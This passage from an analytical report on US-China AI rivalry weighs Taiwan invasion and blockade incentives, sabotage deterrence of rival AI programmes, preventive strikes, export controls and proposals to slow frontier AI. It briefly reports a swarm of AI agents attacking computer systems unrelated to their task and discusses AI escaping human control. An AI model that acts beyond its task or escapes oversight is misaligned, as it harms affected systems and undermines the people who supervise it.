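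Adjusting the calculation illustrates why such a declaration would matter much more than chips. Suppose Beijing would lose 40 by accepting it. Winning a war would then leave China 140 better off than doing nothing, before subtracting the losses from fighting. If war losses and chip losses total 63, the threshold falls to 45 percent. Chip independence would lower it by only about 2 more percentage points.

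In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies also concluded that Beijing is not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification (Liang 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). The assessment cites military factors. Chinese officials know that landing an army on the island would be very hard and might well fail. If they rate their chances as low as that suggests, it makes little difference whether the threshold is 63 percent or 60 percent.

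The assessment corrects the common belief that Xi plans to invade Taiwan by 2027. Many people drew that conclusion after William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by that year. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe the readiness order correctly, but they emphasize how closely 2027 matches Silicon Valley forecasts of AGI. They add that the Party holds its next congress that year and that Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. These coincidences matter less without a Chinese plan to act by a particular date.

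American agencies could be wrong about Xi's intentions, and Xi could change his mind. The agencies' assessment is still better evidence than the published arguments about chips, because they can draw on secret sources. It also fits the weaknesses that Chinese military writers describe in their own forces.

### Arizona and the closing window

America's dependence may not last. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, packaging plants and a research centre there. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029.

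Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that moving chip production to Arizona gives China a "shrinking window of opportunity". While America depends on Taiwan's chip factories, stopping them would seriously slow American AI. Once Arizona can supply enough chips, an attack on Taiwan would do it much less damage. A government that wanted to exploit this dependence would therefore have a reason to act early, just as a declining state may prefer to fight before it weakens further.

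They do not expect the United States to have much chip independence before 2030. Chips made in Arizona may still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of workers and water. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, which is a few years older, expects American dependence to last for decades because TSMC intends to keep its research and best processes in Taiwan. Beijing has less reason to hurry if American dependence on Taiwan declines slowly.

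Chip production in Arizona could also give Beijing a reason to wait. Pham and Scholten warn that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan once it no longer needs the island's factories. A Chinese planner who agreed would expect a later war to be easier, though it would do less harm to American AI.

Under the earlier figures, with a chip loss of 3 and a benefit of 10 from slowing American AI, China now needs a 53 percent chance of success for war to be worthwhile. If American intervention is 70 percent likely, China's chance is 49 percent. Suppose that by the early 2030s China no longer needs TSMC, the benefit of slowing America has fallen to 4, and intervention is only 50 percent likely. China would then need a 56 percent chance of success and have a 55 percent chance. War would still not be worthwhile, but the gap would have narrowed from 4 percentage points to 1. With these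 numbers, the period after America has built its factories is more dangerous than the period before.

That result would reverse if Washington would defend Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, because its willingness to intervene would not fall and only Beijing's reason to act early would remain. McCallion argues that American efforts to strengthen Taiwan's defences could convince Beijing that its chances will only get worse, and so bring on the war they are meant to prevent. An improvement in the PLA would have the opposite effect. Either change could easily outweigh the few points that depend on chips.

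Pham and Scholten would reduce these dangers by having allies share the work of making chips. They support some TSMC production in Arizona as insurance, but oppose rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States. This would keep America interested in Taiwan without leaving the American chip supply defenceless against an earthquake or a blockade. But the compromise would not completely remove either incentive, because the United States would still be somewhat vulnerable and somewhat less committed to Taiwan.

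### Blockade rather than invasion

China could pressure Taiwan without invading. In a blockade, its ships and aircraft would stop some or all traffic until Taiwan made political concessions. Beijing might start with something milder, such as requiring Chinese customs inspections of ships, and claim that it was enforcing its own law.

An invasion would probably stop Taiwan's chip production through fighting, fleeing workers and foreign sanctions. A blockade could leave the factories undamaged but cut off their imported fuel and chemicals. Finished chips are small and usually leave by air, so China would have to stop cargo planes as well as ships to halt exports at once. In a blockade, China wouldn't need to be able to run the factories itself, and it could lift the restrictions when it got what it wanted or exempt countries that cooperated.

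Chinese chip independence could therefore matter more for a blockade than for an invasion. Suppose a successful blockade would bring concessions worth 40, while China would lose 3 in chips and 15 in other ways. China would need a 45 percent chance of success to break even, or 37.5 percent if it lost no chips. Independence lowers the threshold by 7.5 points, compared with 3 for an invasion. The amounts are invented, but independence lowers the threshold more for any limited operation that brings smaller gains than an invasion and involves the same chip loss.

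China might lose fewer of its foreign chipmaking supplies after a series of inspections than after an invasion, because foreign governments would find it harder to agree on cutting off machines and parts. Pham and Scholten think the threat of such measures works best against a full-scale attack, but they argue that it can also deter smaller steps if governments make clear in advance what would trigger retaliation and what China could do to end it. Without such warnings, Beijing might expect to keep most of its foreign supplies during a limited blockade, so its dependence on them would do little to restrain it.

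The March intelligence assessment is less reassuring about a blockade, which would avoid the dangers of an amphibious landing and could happen even if China has no plan to invade in 2027. Beijing has also shown that it will use supplies as leverage. In 2025, it responded to American technology controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Interrupting Taiwan's chip exports would be a far larger step, but Beijing could also present it as a response to American controls and offer to stop if Washington relaxed them.

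A blockade would be easier to start than an invasion, but it could still lead to war. The United States could send warships to escort merchant vessels, and China would then have to let them through or fire on them. Because the United States depends on Taiwan for chips, it would find it harder to wait for a settlement. Every month without new chips would slow the data centres American companies are building. If China had little need for those chips, it could keep the blockade going for longer.

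## The case for and against attacking a rival's AI programme

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would slow American AI only indirectly, and existing data centres would keep running. A government that feared its rival's AI could instead attack the programme itself, by corrupting its software, cutting its power supply or bombing its data centres. The usual argument for such an attack is that the rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and that nothing else will stop it.

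### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of attacks on rival AI programmes could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

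Mazarr summarises the reasoning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND. If only one state had superintelligence, it might dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the technology and endanger them. Its rivals would interfere without waiting to find out which, perhaps with covert operations that spoil a training run or with physical damage to data centres. If each government expects this of the other, neither will try to dominate.

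One attraction of attacking a rival's AI programme is that it requires no treaty and very little trust. Large training runs are hard to hide, and IAPS doubts that American security is good enough to stop China from tracking them.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr recalls the paper's main objections. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would become necessary. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat of attack might encourage it to develop superintelligence faster.

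The missing threshold is a serious problem even for a government with good spies. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is really on the verge of a decisive breakthrough. The intelligence services would notice a real one 80 percent of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

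So about six alarms in seven would be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually start a conflict without good reason. But if it waited for certainty, it might wait too long.

Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first, so both could wait. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest as a series of moves by the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, though possible pre-emptive strikes make it less stable. This only partly supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, because if the two countries are constantly sabotaging each other, the threat of sabotage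 has failed to deter them.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence could also fail because the first side to build AGI could keep its monopoly almost for ever. Each side would then be tempted to release an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. Chinese companies have so far copied American advances within months, so a monopoly may not last. But a government that expected a permanent one could still release an unsafe system too early.

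### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. For the sake of argument, they accept the race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence will be militarily decisive and that governments understand what is at stake, then ask how a rival would respond.

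If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might do so without launching an all-out nuclear war, by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons and hoping the United States would not risk its own cities by escalating. They point out that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it seems less dangerous.

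A country that escaped such an attack would still have to keep control of its AI. The sudden jump in capability that would make superintelligence decisive is also expected to make control hardest. Even if the country kept control, the few people directing the system might gain enough power at home to escape democratic checks. If a country had an independent 80 percent chance of avoiding each of these dangers (war, loss of control and concentrated power), it would have only about a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three.

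Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a government rates mutual restraint at 4, winning alone at 3, both sides racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the dangers of winning alone lower that rating from 3 to 2, the threshold falls to one in three.

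But if winning alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the other side does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses this model. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is closer to Katzke and Futerman, concluding that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The disagreement is about how much winning would be worth, which game theory cannot settle.

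The trap also applies only to an all-or-nothing race. If AI brings large military gains that a rival can match in a few years, the rival has much less reason to attack, and competing for an ordinary technological lead may make sense. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and also that a race would not provoke an attack if the rival does not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. Secrecy looks unlikely for a project of this size, but Chinese doubts about superintelligence and the close contest between US and Chinese models make the trap less dangerous for now.

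### What a leader would have to believe

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the judgements that would push a government towards war or away from it. The main ones are how large and sudden the shift in power will be, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and what the alternatives are. The study is a revised version of a working paper published in May 2025.

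A simple calculation shows how these judgements interact. Let p be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if left alone, w the share of that danger that an attack would remove, L the loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

p × w × L > C

In this example, L is 100 and all the numbers are invented. Air strikes remove 40 percent of the danger but cause an expected loss of 20, made up of 5 from the fighting and 15 from a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would cause a loss of 300. A cyberattack removes 10 percent of the danger and causes a loss of 3.

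| Leader's belief | Benefit of air strikes (cost 20) | Benefit of a cyberattack (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will be decisive (p = 0.125) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Convinced that the rival will dominate (p = 0.8) | 32 | 8 |
| Convinced, but expects to copy the breakthrough in time (p = 0.4) | 16 | 4 |

A leader who doubts AI's importance does nothing. One who is convinced of it has reason both to hack the rival's programme and to attack it militarily, while one who expects to copy the rival's work stops at hacking. A leader's belief about AI, or the option of copying, can therefore make the difference between peace and war even if the military facts are the same.

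Few leaders seem convinced so far that AI will shift the balance of power greatly and quickly. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They warn that this disbelief, though it makes preventive war less likely, could also lead governments to ignore the danger of AI escaping human control.

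Mazarr has a better reason for expecting leaders to stay calm. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries will still need testing, and factories will still have to produce the new goods. This is a fair point about military power, but it is less reassuring about AI itself, because research at the leading American laboratories sped up considerably in 2026.

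Estimates of the computing power added since 2022 suggest that China would have to destroy about 86 percent of America's AI chips just to draw level. If it destroyed half of them and American supply continued at the recent pace, which had been doubling total capacity every nine months, the United States would replace the loss in a little over five months. An attacker could delay the next frontier model by concentrating on the few largest clusters, but developers could then move the work elsewhere.

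An American attack on China's AI programme might cause a longer delay than a Chinese attack on America's, because China has fewer chips and export controls make it hard to buy more. But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and people around the world have already downloaded their open-weight models. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but the trained model might survive on a few hard drives. Neither attack would remove the researchers' knowledge. The United States could probably do more damage than China, but it has less reason to attack while it leads.

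China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so even a successful raid on data centres could lead to a catastrophic war. A cyberattack would be less likely to do so, particularly if the victim could not prove who was responsible. Sabotage therefore seems much more likely than bombing, but also less likely to stop a determined rival.

Instead of attacking, a government that fears falling behind can steal the rival's models, hire its researchers, build more data centres, negotiate limits or rely on its own nuclear weapons. An attack looks sensible only if all these options seem too slow or too weak.

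The United States went through a similar debate over China's first nuclear bomb. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities, and the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. Unlike then, China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, and data centres are easier to replace than a country's first nuclear plants.

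Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk makes sense, because leaders would attack only if they held several of these beliefs at once. The danger would grow if leaders came to expect a large, rapid shift and thought they could still prevent it. As Burdette and Demelash argue, it would probably be greatest when one state already had a monopoly on AGI. That state would know from experience what AGI could do, while a government trying to prevent the first AGI would be risking war based on a forecast. The state with the monopoly might also have new weapons that made an attack seem safer.

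### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Much of the argument depends on whether AI could stop a nuclear-armed country from retaliating. James Fearon argues in the volume from Perry World House and RAND that it could not. An attacker would need to destroy nearly every missile and submarine at once, and could never test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their control systems off outside networks and find other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

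Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers, and AI gives an enemy a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one launcher survives, and a single missile could destroy a city.

However, the results might not be independent, because a flaw in the command system, or in software that all the launchers share, could disable many weapons at once. Rendall and colleagues regard AI as a powerful tool against cyber defences, including those that protect command systems. Such an attack would threaten Fearon's argument more than better submarine hunting would, though keeping control systems off outside networks is one possible defence.

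Rendall and colleagues are also less willing to rule out surprises from superintelligence. They cite other writers who compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison supports humility about the distant future, but it is a weak argument for attacking a rival now, because a government that cannot say how the rival's AI would disarm it cannot say that an attack is necessary.

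Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same volume that false beliefs could still be dangerous. A government that feared for its deterrent might prepare to launch on warning or hand some launch decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues think automation would appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. These measures would protect the deterrent from attack but make accidental war more likely.

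In Fearon's view, the risk of retaliation deters both the leading country and the one behind from attacking. But if governments expect deterrence to fail once a rival has AGI, they may see the months before then as their last chance to stop the rival. The attack Katzke and Futerman describe takes place in that period.

### The CNAS proposal and its Chinese critics

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report of 27 August 2026 by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, brought this debate into the news. It recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models.

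According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, a country that had fallen behind in AI could infiltrate the leader's facilities or launch cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also bomb data centres with conventional weapons. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

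Stokes proposes studying strikes, though the headlines made it sound more like a call to carry them out. But the options do include preventive strikes before China has AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Stokes imagines that China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, although the United States currently leads in frontier models.

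William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to attack based on how China might use its data centres. He warned that such an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers, according to Chinesepress.com (2026), a Chinese-language news site. Another objection, from CNAS's own analysis, is that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case an American president would have no clear moment to order a strike.

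The news site Guancha (2026) used "reckless in the extreme" in its headline and said the idea would push a technological contest towards war. The phrase echoes Hartung, an American. Chinesepress.com conceded that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. It said China opposes turning technology into a weapon and supports human control over military uses of AI.

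Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, told Kankan News (2026) that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon, when it would be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet. Peng also thought the proposal showed that the United States was growing impatient. The comparison with the internet fits the Chinese emphasis on spreading AI through the economy, and it makes an attack on data centres look like an attack on ordinary civilian life. But if nearly all technology will rest on AGI, a government might fear exclusion from it more than it fears one new weapon.

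News sites and a single researcher are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but they show how readily an American planning exercise can look like a threat. Chinese officials who took the exercise seriously would have good reason to disperse and protect their data centres, which would make any later strike less effective. They might also become more likely to believe that the United States would use an AI lead to threaten China's survival. A private exercise, however, might persuade American officials that a strike would achieve very little.

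### What role-players can show

No government has bombed another's AI programme, so researchers have turned to simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's exercises about the arrival of AGI. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion AGI programme. Participants, led by a simulated American national security adviser, discussed what this meant for the United States and how to respond. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

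This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that expectations about AI affect the risk of war. But it does not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggression, because people who already favoured tough policies towards China may also have been more likely to hold that belief. A better test would randomly assign people to briefings that described the advantage as large or small, then compare their decisions.

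Intelligence Rising is a longer-running tabletop exercise about competition between governments, including the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. By 2024 its facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years. They found that AI races tended to be destabilising and that cybersecurity was crucial. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. These observations help identify problems that arise during a race, but they come mainly from the facilitators' experience, and the game's rules determine how quickly AI improves and how much power it brings. The games are therefore not evidence of how often a real race would end in war.

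A simulation that was not about AI may show more about the danger of misunderstanding. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis exercise in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Similarly, if one government moved forces to protect its data centres, the other could think it was preparing an attack.

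Role-players can show how people reason from given assumptions and which signals they misread, and can suggest options that planners have overlooked, but they cannot show what Xi Jinping believes about AGI or what the security services tell him. Americans who play Chinese leaders bring American ideas about China. No participant, Chinese or American, risks a career, a family or a country by choosing to attack. Participants may therefore be bolder than real leaders, or they may be more cautious because they are not frightened.

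### When neither side clearly leads

Near-parity makes a deliberate war less attractive. A government that thinks it can win the race, or at least stay close, has little reason to risk bombing its rival and less reason to fear that the rival will suddenly dominate it. Katzke and Futerman's exception for a close race fits today's frontier models better than computing power, where the American lead is large. If automated research makes computing power more important, China could still see an American project as a threat even if that project's latest released model was only slightly better than China's own.

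A close race is also harder to judge. Suppose intelligence estimates of the gap have a typical error (standard deviation) of three months. Analysts would name the wrong leader about 1 percent of the time if the real gap were seven months, but about 31 percent of the time if it were a month and a half. When the gap is that small, both governments could believe they were ahead, or both could believe they were behind.

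In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. A faster race would shorten this uncertainty only if competitors revealed their progress, and close competitors have strong reasons not to.

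Small acts of sabotage also become more useful when the race is close. A cyberattack that delays a project by three months only shortens a seven-month lead, but it reverses a one-month lead. Such attacks are also hard to trace, as Mueller points out, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Large training runs sometimes fail because of faulty chips or programming mistakes, so a laboratory might not know whether it had suffered an attack or an accident. If its government wrongly blamed the rival, a software bug could start the exchange of sabotage that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

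## Export controls, slowdowns and waiting as ways to gain time

A government that fears its rival's AI has less dangerous ways to gain time than sabotage. The United States can try to lengthen its lead by withholding chips, and China can try to wait out that lead while its own chips improve. Either country could also slow its own laboratories, but it has little reason to if it expects the other to keep going at full speed.

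### How much time export controls buy

If China's AI computing power would double every nine months without export controls, as the world's total does, a measure that removes a fifth of it sets China back about three months, and one that removes half sets it back nine. If the measure also slows growth, so that China's computing power doubles only every 12 months, the delay keeps growing, and China needs four years for the progress it would otherwise have made in three. Bans on finished chips mostly take away part of the supply, while bans on chipmaking tools can slow its growth for years.

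American supporters of export controls consider them Washington's best tool. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because Washington tightened the controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI. In the other, Chinese developers are close behind because Washington did too little or relaxed the rules. The company warns that the opportunity to "lock in that lead" may not last long.

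Good evidence indicates that the controls cause a chip shortage. Chinese model builders complain of one, and Chinese buyers have gone to great trouble to smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, which would make little sense if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. It is harder to show that the shortage has slowed Chinese models. Their lag behind American models on Epoch's index averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and has not clearly grown since. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have caught up without them, but nobody can observe that. Much of the effect may also come later if, as Lin Junyang suggested, the shortage mostly limits research on future models.

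The controls also had large gaps for most of this period. In November, the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), issued its rule against remote use, which should close one of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies there. Much will depend on how officials interpret "significant". If they are strict, Chinese developers will lose computing power that never appeared in counts of chips inside China.

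### The H200 and Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to make its own chips and a captive market for them. According to *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026), Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the most effective advocate of keeping the Chinese market open. President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China was a chance to see whether Chinese companies would return to Nvidia if they could.

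The Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case in January 2026. By July it had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Washington seemed to be in more of a hurry than Beijing, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

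Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but had no plans to send more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded most of those sales at other times, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

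American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it is Beijing that is keeping these H200 chips out of mainland data centres. There are as many of them as the Ascend 910C chips Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, and an H200 is more powerful than a 910C. If the report is right, Beijing has left idle more computing power than Huawei planned to supply with the 910C that year, even though Chinese companies' demand is growing.

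The deliveries make Beijing's motives a little clearer than they were in May, when no H200s had arrived. Officials who seriously feared tampering would probably not have let ByteDance and Tencent receive thousands of the chips. Rationing fits better with wanting to give companies the minimum they need and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. But it does not prove that Beijing expects those suppliers to catch up soon, because it might also ration the chips if it expected Washington to cut off the H200 again.

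James reports that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August. The export controls probably helped, because companies that could not buy from Nvidia had to buy from Huawei. But the controls did not create China's policy of self-reliance. Xi wanted core technologies "in our own hands" in 2018, four years before the broad controls, and Beijing kept to that aim after Washington relaxed the rules.

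Selling chips to keep China dependent is unlikely to work on a large scale, because Beijing won't allow it. However, a ban guarantees Huawei customers, whose money pays for developing better chips. Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Huawei can do with that money, but they will matter less if China gets working EUV machines around 2030. The controls look better suited to gaining several years than to preserving a lead indefinitely.

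### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American companies to use some of their time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such dangers.

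Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. He said the United States could follow the plan without losing its lead. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

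In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlined legislation to slow development. Under one proposal, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, the company could still sell the new model and do research with older ones. The wait would slow the process by which a lead in AI might produce an even larger lead.

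In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, assumptions that favor the proposal. The figures are medians with wide ranges of uncertainty. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

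| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down.

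Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is closer to Amodei than to Lifland on what the United States can do alone. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and both support three export-control bills in Congress. The disagreement with Lifland comes largely from different estimates of how much time safety research needs. A lead of five to seven months could cover a two-month delay, but not one of several years.

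### Why Chinese commentators see containment

Chinese commentators paid more attention to the proposed chip controls than to the safety argument. The *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, said Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models, according to Stan.

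The tabloid carries little authority, but others shared its view. Stan quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". People's Daily Online, the Party newspaper's website, also carried the tabloid's report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

A second *Global Times* article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), extended the charge to Amodei's American opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. The experts quoted in the article replied that both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said officials wanted to preserve American supremacy and companies were using talk of a slowdown to pressure Chinese competitors. "They all want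 others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

Lobbying has added to these suspicions. Anthropic gave the political group Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. A Shanghai-based observer told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo that the money funded advertisements for Republican candidates who wanted tighter controls on China. Kuo and Kuo confirm the donations but treat the observer's wider theory, involving several Western newspapers, as speculation.

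### Who gains from a slowdown

How a pause affects each country depends on who complies with it and what it covers. If the United States leads by seven months and both countries improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the American lead is about 8.2 points, and three months of progress adds 3.5 points.

| Who stops for three months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 8.2 points |
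| Both countries | 8.2 points |
| Only the United States | 4.7 points |
| Only China | 11.7 points |

A pause by both countries therefore preserves the American lead, which is one reason for Beijing to be wary of a pause. If the United States pauses alone, China gains, but it may gain less than the table implies, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy.

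A cap on AI capability would suit China better than a pause in development. If both countries agreed to build nothing better than today's best American model, Chinese developers could keep working until they matched it, perhaps within a year. The United States would then have given up its lead in models, though not in computing power. If both countries instead stopped developing models entirely, China could keep putting AI into factories, while American companies could keep adding computing power much faster than Chinese ones and might be in a stronger position when development resumed.

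Xiang's complaint about the whole package is therefore reasonable. If a waiting period delays American AI by two months and export controls delay Chinese AI by three, the American lead grows by a month. Amodei openly wants to keep that lead. A Chinese official could fully accept the safety argument and still think the combination is bad for China.

The claim that both sides of the American debate amount to the same policy is much weaker. Without limits, an American company might automate its research and advance faster than China could follow. The waiting period would restrain that automation, which is the most plausible route to a decisive American advantage. China would benefit even if it never adopted a similar limit, so Beijing has more reason to welcome this part of Amodei's plan than the published reactions suggest.

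Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small counterexample, but Lifland estimates that it delays full automation of research by only two weeks. Chinese officials can reasonably wait for something larger before changing their minds. They would also need a way to check whether American companies were keeping their promises. A White House accord that Amodei cites encourages companies across the industry to admit outside evaluators, but Beijing may not trust evaluators whom American companies let in.

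### Why Beijing may wait, and what could change its mind

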